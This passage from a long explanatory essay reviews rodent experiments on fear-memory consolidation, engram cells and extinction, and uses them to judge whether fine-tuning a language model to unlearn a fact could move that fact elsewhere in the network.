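The brain can also make up for a lost hippocampus by learning the same thing again. *Prefrontal microcircuit underlies contextual learning after hippocampal loss* (Zelikowsky, Bissiere and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats received four pairings of a tone and a shock, and some then had the dorsal hippocampus destroyed. After about ten days of recovery, the lesioned rats showed much less fear of the chamber than rats that had sham surgery. After all the rats were trained again in the same way, the two groups' fear of the chamber did not differ significantly. With only eight rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but other experiments have found the same pattern.

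Such rats need only a little extra training. After a single shock, rats with dorsal lesions freeze less than intact rats, even if they had several minutes to explore the chamber. After three shocks they freeze just as much. Rats with no detectable hippocampus can learn normally from five shocks, although giving ten shocks *before* the lesion does not preserve the original fear. (A few laboratories have found that complete lesions also impair the new learning.) Marks and colleagues conclude from such results that learning without a hippocampus is possible but less efficient, and takes more shocks or sessions.

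Studies disagree about how long the new memory lasts. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which it faded faster than a normal memory, and others in which it lasted as long as 30 days. The memory may also be less precise. Zelikowsky and colleagues' lesioned rats froze less in a very different chamber than in the one where they had been shocked, but earlier work suggests that such rats struggle to tell similar chambers apart.

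Zelikowsky and colleagues combined lesions to find the region that does the learning. Rats without a dorsal hippocampus could still learn to fear a chamber, but not if they had also lost either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex before training. The two areas had to work together. In one experiment, two groups of rats lost the dorsal hippocampus, the prelimbic cortex on one side of the brain and the infralimbic cortex on one side. Rats with both cortical lesions in the same hemisphere still had a working pair in the other, and they learned. Rats with one cortical lesion in each hemisphere had no intact pair, and they did not learn.

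In rats with a hippocampus, destroying only the prelimbic cortex left day-old fear of the chamber normal. Recalling the fear raised prelimbic activity above baseline in rats without a dorsal hippocampus, but not in rats with one. So the prelimbic cortex became necessary for this memory only because the hippocampus was missing during training.

None of this is transfer, because the dorsal hippocampus was gone before the second training session and could not have passed the new memory to the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex must have learned from the chamber and the shocks. But a researcher who saw only the end result, a rat without a dorsal hippocampus that needs its prefrontal cortex to fear the chamber, could easily conclude that the memory had moved there. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would need to know what the rat had experienced since the lesion.

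It is less clear why the prefrontal cortex doesn't learn enough the first time, when the hippocampus is still working. One suggestion is that an active hippocampus suppresses learning in other systems. If so, the suppression has limits, because in the repeated-session experiment in *Making context memories independent of the hippocampus* (Lehmann, Sparks et al., 2009), the rats had an intact hippocampus throughout training and other regions still learned enough to support the fear.

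### A long reminder brings the hippocampus back

A memory that no longer seems to depend on the hippocampus can also become dependent on it again. *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation* reports experiments in which researchers returned mice to the chamber for three or ten minutes without a shock. They then immediately infused the dorsal hippocampus with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. Recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable, and the cells that hold it then need new proteins to stabilize it again. If blocking those proteins in the hippocampus weakens the memory, the hippocampus probably helped to hold it.

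A three-minute reminder was enough for anisomycin to reduce freezing in the next test when the fear was a day old. When the fear was four weeks old, the drug had no effect after a three-minute reminder but reduced freezing after a ten-minute one. The longer reminder also made later recall of the old fear depend on the hippocampus again.

The same paper also reports that memantine, a drug that increases the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, made mice gradually forget a recent fear of the chamber. The drug affected eight-week-old fear only if the mice had first had a ten-minute reminder. Four weeks with a running wheel, which also promotes new neurons, likewise weakened the old fear only after a reminder. These results are hard to reconcile with a complete, independent copy of the memory in the cortex, which should have preserved the fear whatever happened in the hippocampus. Park and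 Kaang suggest that the reactivated hippocampal memory serves as a scaffold for adding new information to the old.

The three-minute result does not necessarily contradict Goshen and colleagues' finding that mice needed CA1 from the start of a five-minute test, because the two experiments measured different things. A brief reminder might use the hippocampus without making its memory unstable or activating enough cells to raise *c-fos* noticeably. Goshen and colleagues saw only modest CA1 activity when mice recalled month-old fear, yet silencing CA1 abolished the fear. They suggest that a small number of active cells is enough by then.

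Testing the same animals repeatedly complicates an experiment because each test is also a reminder. The mice with the artificial receptor returned to the chamber several times between the first and last tests, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have altered the memory. Freezing stayed stable across tests, but different brain regions could have produced it at different times.

Interpreting any lesion result therefore requires knowing how long the rest of the system had to adjust before the test, and what it could have learned in that time. Silencing the hippocampus with light only during the test leaves almost no time to adjust. Silencing it for half an hour lets a mouse fall back on information it already has, and a new round of shocks lets the mouse learn the danger again. Similarly, interpreting results from a damaged language model requires knowing how much training it received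 after the damage, and on what data.

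## Prefrontal cells that hold the fear memory from the first day

Silencing CA1 shows that something outside it changes in the weeks after conditioning, but it doesn't show whether the cortex acquires the memory during those weeks or already has a record that the mouse can't use yet. To find out, experimenters have to mark cortical cells on the day of the shocks and test the same cells later.

In *Engrams and circuits crucial for systems consolidation of a memory*, Kitamura, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) looked for *engram cells* in mice. These are neurons that are active during learning and that bring the memory back when they are reactivated later.

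### Marking cells on the day of the shocks

The method relies on the activity-dependent gene *c-fos*. Kitamura and colleagues gave mice extra DNA that makes a protein called tTA whenever *c-fos* switches on. tTA in turn switches on another gene, which the experimenters choose. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the animals' food, blocks tTA. The experimenters withdrew it for 24 hours, conditioned the mice and restored it immediately, so the label went mainly to cells that were active during learning. (It presumably also reached some cells that had been active in the home cage that day.)

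The chosen gene determines what researchers can do with the labelled cells. One gene lets blue light make them fire, and another lets green light silence them. A third produces tetanus toxin, which stops a cell from passing signals on. A fourth only makes the nucleus glow green, so researchers can count the cells.

Each mouse spent five minutes in the chamber and received three shocks. The experimenters studied labelled cells in the prefrontal cortex (the prelimbic area and the front part of the anterior cingulate), the dentate gyrus of the hippocampus, and the basolateral amygdala. To test whether the chamber reactivated these cells, they returned mice to it, examined their brains an hour later, and counted how many labelled and unlabelled cells contained c-Fos.

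Kitamura and colleagues also used light to block the fibres running between regions. Many of these fibres came from the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. They graph freezing levels without giving the percentages, so the table shows only the direction of each significant effect.

| Intervention | Mice | Freezing on days 2 to 8 | Freezing on days 12 to 22 |
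|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate prefrontal engram cells in a different chamber | 6 | More (day 2) | More (day 12) |
| Silence prefrontal engram cells during the test | 10 | No effect (day 2) | Less (day 12) |
| Stimulate hippocampal engram cells in a different chamber | 4 | More (day 5) | More (day 15) |
| Block entorhinal fibres in prefrontal cortex during conditioning | 10, and 10 controls | No effect (days 2 and 8) | Less (days 15 and 22) |
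| Block the same fibres during the test | 10, and 8 controls | No effect (days 2 and 8) | No effect (days 15 and 22) |
| Block amygdala fibres in prefrontal cortex during conditioning | 6, and 6 controls | No effect (days 2 and 8) | Less on day 22, not significant on day 15 |
| Block entorhinal fibres in the amygdala during conditioning | 12, and 12 controls | Less (days 2 and 8) | Less (days 15 and 22) |
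| Block the same fibres during the test | 10, and 10 controls | Less (days 2 and 8) | No effect (days 15 and 22) |
| Silence the prefrontal engram cells' fibres in the amygdala during the test | 10 | No effect (day 2) | Less (day 12) |

### Silent on day 2, needed on day 12

On day 2 the prefrontal cells formed a *silent engram*, meaning that artificial stimulation could trigger the memory but natural recall did not use the cells. Flashing blue light on them four times a second made mice freeze in a chamber where they had never been shocked. But returning mice to the original chamber activated these cells no more than their neighbours, and silencing them did not change freezing. By day 12 or 13, the original chamber did reactivate the cells, and silencing them reduced freezing.

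The cells had also grown more *spines*, the small bumps on a neuron's branches where it receives most of its excitatory input. The published counts work out to about 8.2 spines per 10 micrometres of branch on day 2 and 9.5 on day 12.

The stimulation result on day 2 is the main evidence that these cells were already involved in fear, and it is not very strong. It comes from six mice, with a p-value of 0.034. Flashing the light at the conventional rate of 20 times a second had no effect in eight mice on either day.

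The hippocampal cells changed in the opposite direction. The chamber reactivated them on day 2 but not on day 13, and they lost spines, from about 10.4 per stretch of dendrite on day 5 to 8.5 on day 15. Stimulating them still made mice freeze on day 15.

The chamber reactivated the labelled amygdala cells about equally well on days 2 and 13, and Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the same cells support the fear throughout. They did not silence those cells directly, so the claim that the mice needed them rests on their experiments with fibres entering the amygdala and on a 1996 study by Maren and colleagues, in which amygdala lesions abolished both recent and old fear.

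### Interrupting the prefrontal cells' inputs

Blocking the entorhinal fibres in the prefrontal cortex during the five minutes of conditioning didn't affect how much the mice froze on days 2 and 8, but made them freeze less than controls on days 15 and 22. This is probably the most persuasive result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on labelling or stimulating engram cells. Blocking the same fibres during the tests had no effect at any delay, so the mice needed them to set up the later memory but not to recall it.

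Edith Lesburguères and colleagues argued in 2011 that lasting memories require early "tagging" of cortical networks. Kitamura and colleagues suggest that this tagging may produce the immature prefrontal cells they found. Location seems to matter, because blocking entorhinal fibres in the rear part of the anterior cingulate or in the retrosplenial cortex, further back in the brain, did not affect the memory at any delay.

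The prefrontal cells also needed input from the amygdala, which supplies information about the shock. Exploring a chamber without shocks did not increase the number of active prefrontal cells, and blocking the amygdala's fibres during conditioning prevented the increase that normally follows a shock. Blocking these fibres affected later fear less than blocking the entorhinal fibres did, and the effect reached significance only on day 22.

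To test whether the prefrontal cells needed the hippocampus after conditioning, the experimenters used tetanus toxin to block the output of hippocampal engram cells. Twelve days later, the chamber no longer preferentially reactivated the prefrontal engram cells (five mice and five controls). The prefrontal cells also had fewer spines, about 7.8 per stretch of dendrite compared with 9.8 in controls, which suggests they had failed to mature.

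Kitamura and colleagues report no freezing scores for these mice, so the experiment doesn't show that the mice lost their old fear. The missing reactivation is also hard to interpret because the toxin was probably still working during the test. The prefrontal cells may have needed hippocampal input to mature, or only to respond during the test. The spine counts favour the first explanation. A later experiment cited by Park and Kaang also fits it: destroying engram cells in either CA1 or the retrosplenial cortex impaired both the maturation of prefrontal engram cells and the formation of remote memory.

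### What moved and what was already there

Kitamura and colleagues propose that prefrontal cells take up the memory on the first day and that the hippocampus then helps them mature, whereas in the standard model the cortex receives the memory gradually. In terms of the "Ghent" example, their account is closer to prior duplication than to relocation. Control of recall moved over the two weeks. Freezing at first depended on entorhinal fibres reaching the amygdala, but by the second or third week it depended on fibres from the prefrontal engram cells instead.

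It is less certain how much of the memory the prefrontal cortex contained on the first day. The experimenters label the cells that are active during learning and later use light to activate exactly those cells. The label therefore determines which cells to activate, information that the brain may not yet have stored in a form it could use. The cells only need a working connection to the fear system to make the mouse freeze, even if they can't distinguish one chamber from another.

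Kitamura and colleagues followed 220 prefrontal cells in three living mice and found that about 11% responded to the shocks. On day 2, these cells' activity did not differ between the shock chamber and another chamber, but on day 15 they were more active in the shock chamber. The cells may already have stored the difference on day 2, even though the shock chamber could not yet make them show it, or the hippocampus may have supplied it later.

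*Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* (2026) describes a network model in which the hippocampus supplies part of the content. Fixed connections select the cortical cells during learning, but the links among those cells are too weak for the sight and smell of the chamber to activate them as a group. During sleep, the hippocampus replays its own pattern, which reactivates the cortical cells and strengthens the links among them. The cells are therefore present from the first day, but the connections that turn them into a memory of that chamber develop later. A model can't establish that mouse brains work this way, but this one shows that finding the cells early is compatible with some transfer of content.

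On day 15, the chamber no longer activated the hippocampal cells, but stimulating them with light still produced freezing, so the memory trace was suppressed rather than lost. Similarly, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017), from the same laboratory, found that stimulating engram cells with light still produced full recall in animals with amnesia caused by blocking protein synthesis after learning. Kitamura and colleagues speculate that the hippocampal trace eventually loses its information, but they could not keep the cells labelled long enough to find out.

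The claim that the hippocampal cells fall silent also needs some caution, because it rests on c-Fos counts in the dentate gyrus at about two weeks. In Goshen and colleagues' mice, CA1 was still needed despite modest c-Fos activity, and Wiltgen's laboratory saw the original hippocampal cells reactivated at two weeks. So some parts of the hippocampus may still use the original memory after the dentate gyrus cells stop responding.

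### Learning a second chamber

If learning prepares cells in the cortex and the following weeks make them usable, a later memory of the same kind might not need the same wait. Concina, Renna and colleagues tested this in rats in *Prior fear learning enables the rapid assimilation of new fear memories* (2022). One group received five shocks, about 50 seconds apart, in a first chamber. A comparison group received five rapid shocks as soon as they entered and came out within seven seconds, too soon to learn to fear the place. Two weeks later, both groups learned to fear a different chamber.

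The experimenters injected CNQX into the anterior cingulate either an hour or a day after the second training session. CNQX blocks the receptors that carry most fast excitatory signals between neurons. The rats returned to the second chamber four days after training, when the drug should have worn off, so any loss of fear would come from disrupted storage of the memory, not disrupted recall.

| Earlier experience | Gap before the second chamber | When the anterior cingulate received CNQX | Rats given CNQX | Less fear of the second chamber? |
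|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to fear a first chamber | 2 weeks | 24 hours after the second session | 12 | Yes |
| Learned to fear a first chamber | 2 weeks | 1 hour after the second session | 10 | Yes |
| Immediate shocks only | 2 weeks | 24 hours after the second session | 11 | No |
| Immediate shocks only | 2 weeks | 1 hour after the second session | 13 | No |
| Explored a first chamber without shocks | 2 weeks | 24 hours after the second session | 12 | No |
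| Learned to fear a first chamber | 7 hours | 24 hours after the second session | 10 | No |
| Learned to fear a first chamber | 24 hours | 24 hours after the second session | 11 | No |
| Learned to fear a first chamber | 2 weeks | 24 hours after each session | 8 | No |

A memory a few days old depended on the anterior cingulate only in rats that had learned to fear another chamber two weeks before. The result in rats without that earlier learning matched Frankland's experiment. Anisomycin given an hour after the second session also impaired the memory in the rats with earlier learning, so the anterior cingulate seems to have been storing something almost at once.

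In the last row of the table, blocking the anterior cingulate a day after the *first* session apparently prevented it from taking part in the second memory two weeks later. That supports early tagging, since the cortex had to be active soon after the first learning to develop its later role. However, Concina and colleagues compared the last three groups, and the rats that had only explored a chamber, with one another and not with rats given saline, so they could have missed a moderate effect shared by all four groups.

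The rats could have frozen in the second chamber because their old fear of the first one spread to a similar place. Concina and colleagues addressed this possibility in a parallel experiment with tones, where earlier learning had the same effect on a part of the auditory cortex. The effect remained when they used procedures or sounds that reduced the spread of fear between the two sounds. They don't report an equivalent control for the chambers.

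Even rats that had already learned to fear one chamber at first needed both the hippocampus and the cortex to remember the second. Destroying the dorsal hippocampus an hour after the second session removed much of the fear, with or without the earlier learning, and temporarily blocking it with CNQX had the same effect. When the experimenters waited a week before making the lesion, rats with the earlier learning kept their fear of the second chamber, while rats without it lost much of theirs.

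So how long a memory depends on the hippocampus can vary with what the animal already knows. Experimenters who count only the days since conditioning may miss this.

### Hippocampal memories that lose detail

Recent work complicates Kitamura and colleagues' account, in which the hippocampal trace simply becomes silent. In *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025) created artificial fear memories using cells in one region at a time. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus or the prelimbic cortex while mice explored chamber A. Two days later, they shocked the mice in chamber C while reactivating the labelled cells with light. The mice later froze in chamber A, where they had never received a shock.

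The experimenters then compared freezing in A with freezing in a third chamber, B. When they had built the memory around hippocampal cells, the mice froze more in A than in B after two days, but about equally in both after 14 days. When they had built it around prelimbic cells, the mice did not distinguish the chambers at either delay.

The loss of detail in the hippocampal memories depended on new neurons, which the dentate gyrus still produces in adult mice. Radiation that cut the production of these neurons by about 80% kept the hippocampal memories precise at 14 days but did not change the prelimbic memories. So the hippocampus does not necessarily keep a detailed version of an old memory.

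Golbabaei and colleagues acknowledge that stimulating hippocampal cells during the shocks probably activated cortical cells too, so neither kind of memory was confined to one region. Their results seem to conflict with Kitamura and colleagues' finding that prefrontal engram cells come to respond specifically to the original chamber. The reason might be that Golbabaei and colleagues labelled prelimbic cells during exploration without shocks, which did not raise prefrontal activity in Kitamura and colleagues' experiment. The labelled cells may therefore have had little to do with chamber A in particular.

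Ko, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, studied the wiring behind the loss of detail in ordinary fear memories. As Golbabaei and colleagues summarize it, engram cells in the dentate gyrus gradually lost contacts with inhibitory cells in CA3, while excitatory connections from CA3 to CA1 engram cells increased. Engram cells in CA3 and CA1 then became active in other chambers as well as the original one. Preventing the growth of new neurons stopped this rewiring, and promoting their growth made it happen sooner.

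The hippocampal cells that support a memory can also change. In *Reconstructing a new hippocampal engram for systems reconsolidation and remote memory updating* (2025), Lei, Kang and colleagues found that recalling an old memory recruited a new group of hippocampal engram cells while the original group was silent. The same may have happened when a ten-minute reminder made month-old fear depend on the hippocampus again. If so, the renewed dependence doesn't show that the original trace is in use again.

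### What makes a cortical memory last

*Neocortical synaptic engrams for remote contextual memories* gives a more direct measure of maturation than spine counts. Twenty-eight days after conditioning, engram cells in the rear part of the anterior cingulate had stronger excitatory connections with one another than with neighbouring cells. The retrosplenial cortex showed no such difference. So only some of the regions involved in old memories seem to strengthen their connections this way.

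Regions other than the hippocampus may also determine which cortical memories last. *Thalamocortical transcriptional gates coordinate memory stabilization* (2025) examined a circuit from the thalamus to the anterior cingulate. According to The Transmitter's article *To persist, memories surf molecular waves from thalamus to cortex*, thirsty mice ran through a virtual corridor with two places to get water, one of which they encountered more often. After a week of training they had learned both, but 15 to 30 days later they remembered only the more frequent one. Disrupting the circuit with light prevented even that memory from lasting.

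The researchers also disabled individual genes that regulate the activity of many others. They identified three that were needed to keep the memory but not to form it. *Camta1* in the thalamus was needed to keep it for days, while *Tcf4* in the thalamus and *Ash1l* in the anterior cingulate were needed to keep it for weeks. Rockefeller University's *How the brain decides what to remember* describes the genes as a series of timers, each sustaining the memory longer than the last.

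These mice learned about water over many trials, so the same genes may not control fear learned in a single session. But Kitamura and colleagues found that prefrontal engram cells receive direct input from the thalamus. The importance of repetition also fits experiments in which spaced training protected fear from hippocampal damage, so a cortical trace formed on the first day probably doesn't mature just because time passes.

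Maturation may not make the cells easier to activate in general, either. *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* (2026) reports that cortical engram cells change how they package their DNA over several weeks, and that these changes reduce how strongly the cells respond to later events. The paper proposes that this protects an old memory from interference by new ones. Stronger links among these cells and weaker responses to other events could make the memory easier to recall in the right chamber and harder to overwrite.

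## What the fear experiments predict about a fine-tuned model

The animal experiments give a reason to expect relocation in language models only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter. Written out, the argument is:

1. A rat's fear of a chamber depends on the hippocampus at first and, some weeks later, does not.
2. This happens because the hippocampus writes the memory into the cortex.
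3. A language model likewise holds a fact in some parts of the network and has other parts that could hold it.
4. Fine-tuning a model to lose a fact writes that fact into a part that did not hold it before.
5. So a fact that developers target with fine-tuning will tend to survive in a new place.

The first premise is true of only some experiments, since several laboratories found that month-old fear memories still needed the hippocampus. The second is plausible but may overstate what gets written, because Kitamura and colleagues found that some prefrontal cells became part of the memory on the first day. The third is fairly safe, because facts are probably already spread over many key-value pairs and developers routinely teach trained models new facts, so there is room for more.

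The argument depends on the fourth premise, which no experiment on rats or mice addresses directly. Judging it requires knowing what writes memories in the brain and whether fine-tuning has a counterpart to that process.

### How the hippocampus could train the cortex

The best-known proposal comes from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, and the hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version. The hippocampus can later reinstate the whole pattern in the neocortex when part of it recurs. It can also do this during rest and sleep, which is called replay. Each repetition strengthens the neocortical connections a little, as in Wiltgen's version of standard consolidation theory, so the hippocampus trains the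 neocortex as well as storing the memory.

In this account, the neocortex learns slowly because a network that learns a new item all at once tends to disrupt what it already knows. A network can fit the new item in if it learns in small steps, mixed with reminders of older material. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who hears Neil Armstrong's words from the Moon at a grandfather's birthday party. If the hippocampus later reinstates the words in many different circumstances, the neocortex will retain the words but not the party.

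Kim and Fanselow's rats froze much more when lesioned 28 days after training than when lesioned after one day. McClelland and colleagues also use this result to reject a simpler explanation, in which the rat forms a fast-fading hippocampal record and a slow-fading cortical one on the first day, and nothing is transferred between them. A lesion would leave only the cortical record, so freezing should not increase with the delay before surgery. Because it did, something outside the damaged tissue must have become stronger. The argument depends on this temporal gradient, which some laboratories did not find. It is also compatible with a cortical record that exists from the first day and then matures.

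Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, turned the idea into a network model with three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment, a "student" for the neocortex and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. The notebook stores each example after one exposure and later replays it. For an input $x$, the student with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$, the notebook supplies the answer it stored, and training reduces the squared difference:

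$$\text{Loss}_{\text{replay}} = (y_{\text{notebook}} - w \cdot x)^2$$

Lowering this loss makes the student reproduce what the notebook contains. With unlimited replay, the student eventually learned every example, including its noise, and its predictions about new cases got worse whenever the environment was noisy. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalization. On this view, reliable relationships reach the cortex while coincidences stay in the hippocampus. Even an arbitrary relationship can be reliable. Paris is always the capital of France, so that fact should consolidate fully, and presumably so should an architect's birthplace.

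When Sun and colleagues disconnected the model's notebook to imitate a hippocampal lesion, predictable experiences produced a temporal gradient and unpredictable ones produced a flat gradient. This might explain why rat laboratories have reported conflicting results. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure the predictability of a given experiment, so for now the model can explain either result after the fact.

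In both accounts, the hippocampus still has the memory while the cortex is learning it, and the learning rule rewards the cortex for matching.

### What gradient difference rewards

Gradient difference has no such reward. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "Ghent" in the forget-set sentence. The forget loss is $-\log p$, and each training step changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial w} \;-\; \eta\,\alpha\,\frac{\partial\, \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}}{\partial w}$$

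where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first term comes from the forget loss. If increasing $w$ would make "Ghent" more likely, this term decreases $w$; if increasing $w$ would make "Ghent" less likely, it increases $w$. The same rule applies to every weight that training may change, whichever layer it is in. If layer 20 began to favour "Ghent" in this sentence, training would push against it there just as it does in layer 12.

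The second term depends only on the retain set. If nothing in that set bears on Lindqvist's birthplace, neither term trains any part of the network to store it. The forget loss trains the whole network away from the birthplace, unlike replay, which trains the cortex to store the fear memory.

Fine-tuning could relocate a fact by accident, even if training doesn't reward it. Many facts share the same weights, so a training step that weakens "Ghent" in one place might strengthen it elsewhere. But this is unlikely to happen for many facts, because singling out one city from a thousand takes about ten bits of information, and the accidental changes would have to match the right ten bits each time.

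The forget loss can also miss some routes to "Ghent". If a route is inactive when the model processes the forget-set sentences, changing its weights slightly may have no effect on $p$, so training would neither build nor remove it. A copy that existed before training could survive this way, which would be prior duplication.

Experiments suggest that gradient ascent tends to spread forgetting to related facts. *UIPE* (2025) fine-tuned a model on target facts and related ones, then ran unlearning on the targets alone. The model got worse at both, because a weight change that damages one fact often damages related ones. The effect on the related facts stopped growing towards the end of unlearning. These experiments measured the model's output, so they can't show what remained in the weights, but they gave no sign that attacking a fact in one place strengthens it in another.

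Other common methods also don't reward any part of the network for acquiring the birthplace. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget-set text as a dispreferred answer instead of raising its loss without limit. This makes training more stable, but it still lowers the probability of "Ghent". Training a model to output "I don't know" rewards only the refusal.

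### When fine-tuning could write the fact somewhere new

The premise could still be true under some conditions, most likely when the retain set implies the fact, as the article about "the Ghent-born architect" does. Even then, training might lower both losses by keeping the old route and limiting it to fewer contexts. Relocation would require training to damage the old route and build a new one.

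Later training could also supply the fact again. Suppose the developers remove "Ghent" and six months later fine-tune the model on architects' biographies. The model may learn the birthplace again, perhaps in different weights. That would be new learning rather than a move, as it was for Zelikowsky and colleagues' retrained rats, and the developers could trace the fact to its source in the training records.

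A third possibility is a penalty on only one part of the network. Developers might penalise any trace of "Ghent" in the hidden state leaving layer 12, while another part of the training still rewards the correct answer. The network could satisfy both by producing "Ghent" in layer 20. The penalty would not be enough without that reward.

Restricting which *weights* can change, by contrast, limits where training can store a fact. If training can alter only layer 12, layer 20 cannot acquire anything. But *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports poor unlearning when only the last two layers could change, even though the gradients there were large. Training more of the network may erase more, but it also leaves more places where a fact could in principle be written.

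### Fear extinction as a closer comparison

Extinction is a better candidate than consolidation for an animal analogue of unlearning. The experimenter repeatedly returns a conditioned animal to the chamber, or plays it the tone, without any shock. The animal gradually stops freezing, so the procedure at least appears to remove a learned response.

An extinguished fear response tends to come back. Giustino and Maren (2015), in *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction*, describe its return after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), in a place other than the one where extinction happened (renewal), and after a shock given without warning (reinstatement). They conclude that extinction leaves the fear memory in place and creates a new safety memory that inhibits the fear. Bouton, in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares the signal to a word with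 two available meanings.

*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* reports that extinction also suppressed rats' fear of a chamber only temporarily. A day after conditioning, the rats spent 30 minutes in the chamber without shocks. The researchers tested them the next day and again one to four weeks later.

Engram-labelling experiments support the idea of two competing memories. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Lacagnina and colleagues found that conditioning and extinction recruited different groups of cells in the mouse dentate gyrus. Activating the extinction cells with light suppressed freezing, and activating the fear cells brought it back. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* adds that the fear cells were less active after extinction and became more active again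 during spontaneous recovery. It also notes that the prefrontal cortex, rather than the extinction cells, might suppress the fear cells directly, with the extinction cells merely registering that the place is now safe.

Extinction probably sometimes changes the original memory. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (2022) reviews experiments in which fear returned less after gradual extinction, or after weak shocks replaced strong ones. One explanation is that when shocks stop abruptly, the animal infers that a new, safe situation has begun and learns about it separately. A gradual change gives the animal more reason to revise what it learned before.

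In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report something like extinction in language models. They used several methods, including gradient difference, to unlearn facts about celebrities in two models with about three billion weights each. They estimated how much each neuron (here, a single number in a hidden vector) influenced the unwanted answer by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes the answer. Unlearning increased the opposition much more than it reduced the support.

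The facts also came back easily. After gradient difference, one of the models got none of the forgotten questions right, but retraining it on a tenth of them raised its accuracy on the others to 48%. When the researchers added a penalty on new opposition, accuracy after retraining was only 15%. So the opposing neurons seem to be part of why the facts could be recovered, although multiplying activity by a gradient gives only a local estimate of what a neuron does.

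This experiment could not have detected relocation. When Yang and colleagues added up the changes in support, they counted a neuron as zero if its support for the answer had increased. A neuron that acquired the fact during unlearning would show such an increase.

Extinction and relocation predict opposite results from disabling the part of the network that fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning works like extinction, that part inhibits "Ghent" and the original memory is intact, so disabling it should bring the answer back. If it works like relocation, that part contains the only remaining copy, and disabling it should destroy the fact permanently.

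An answer's return is less informative. Rewording the question is a reasonable counterpart to changing the place, but the new wording might also activate a copy in another layer. Time has no direct counterpart, because the weights don't change while people use the model. The closest equivalent is further training on unrelated material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that, in small networks whose workings researchers can read, such training mostly reverses the weight changes that erased the concept, which fits suppression better than relocation.

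How well extinction describes unlearning probably depends on the unlearning method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that within a few steps of retraining, models trained to refuse had recovered the forgotten facts almost completely, while models trained with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that hidden states barely change in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply after that, which suggests that the late layers produce much of the forgetting in at least some cases. But a hidden state can stay almost the same overall and still lose the small part that mattered for one fact.

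Inhibition could turn into relocation in one way. A neuron that suppresses "Ghent" specifically when the question is about Lindqvist also records the answer, because the city it suppresses is the correct one. If later training erased the original record, someone might still be able to work out the birthplace from the inhibition.

### Facts that move from a file into the weights

Transfer has a close counterpart in language models, which is training a model to answer without a file it used to need, not unlearning. Suppose software adds a file containing Lindqvist's biography to the model's context (the text it processes along with the question). If someone deletes the file, the model can no longer answer. But if the developers first train the model to give the same answers without the file, it can still answer after the file is deleted.

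Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model a person as a language model with a separate store of memories, and consolidation as fine-tuning the model on the memories it retrieves and the actions that follow. They imagine a "virtual lesion" that deletes one memory from the store. A memory deleted before consolidation can no longer influence behaviour, but one deleted afterwards still can, because the weights have absorbed it. The thought experiment reproduces the temporal gradient because they built it to. It clarifies what transfer would involve, but it's not evidence that transfer happens in rats.

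Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, carried out this kind of transfer in real models, citing both complementary learning systems and Sun and colleagues' theory. Their method has the model read a text, generate questions for which the text would be useful, and answer them with the text present. A copy of the model then learns to give the same answers without it. The main part of the loss measures the difference between the two sets of predictions:

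$$\text{Loss} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{with text}} \,\|\, p_{\text{without text}}\big)$$

KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, so training rewards storing the text's contribution in the weights, which gradient difference does not do.

Zhang and colleagues measure success by the *consolidation rate*, the share of the text's benefit that remains after training when the model no longer has the text. If a model answers 10% of questions correctly without the text, 90% with it, and 81% without it after training, the rate is $(81-10)/(90-10)$, or about 89%. They achieved a similar rate after adding 50 sets of facts in sequence to a model with 14 billion weights, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on other material. AlphaEdit, an existing method for editing facts, had a rate of about 23%.

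The location of the new knowledge is also known, because the method freezes the existing weights and trains only new ones in the MLP blocks. *RoDeL* (2026) goes further and gives each document a separate *adapter*, a small set of weights that developers can attach or detach. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) does the same for contexts in general.

This matters for deletion whenever a model has more than one source of information. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) studies a system that can answer from its weights, an external memory or a search tool, so removing a fact from one leaves the other two available. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls it *backflow* when someone deletes a fact from the external memory and the model regenerates it from its weights.

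In all these cases, the second copy existed before the deletion, or the model made it from a copy that did. The fact entered the weights because earlier training rewarded the answer, not because the file was deleted. Deleting a source after training on it may therefore be too late to keep the fact out of the weights. These cases give no reason to think that fine-tuning against a fact will move it.

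### Research that links consolidation to forgetting in networks

Several recent papers connect these fields, but none discussed here tests whether unlearning stores a fact in a part of the network that did not have it before.

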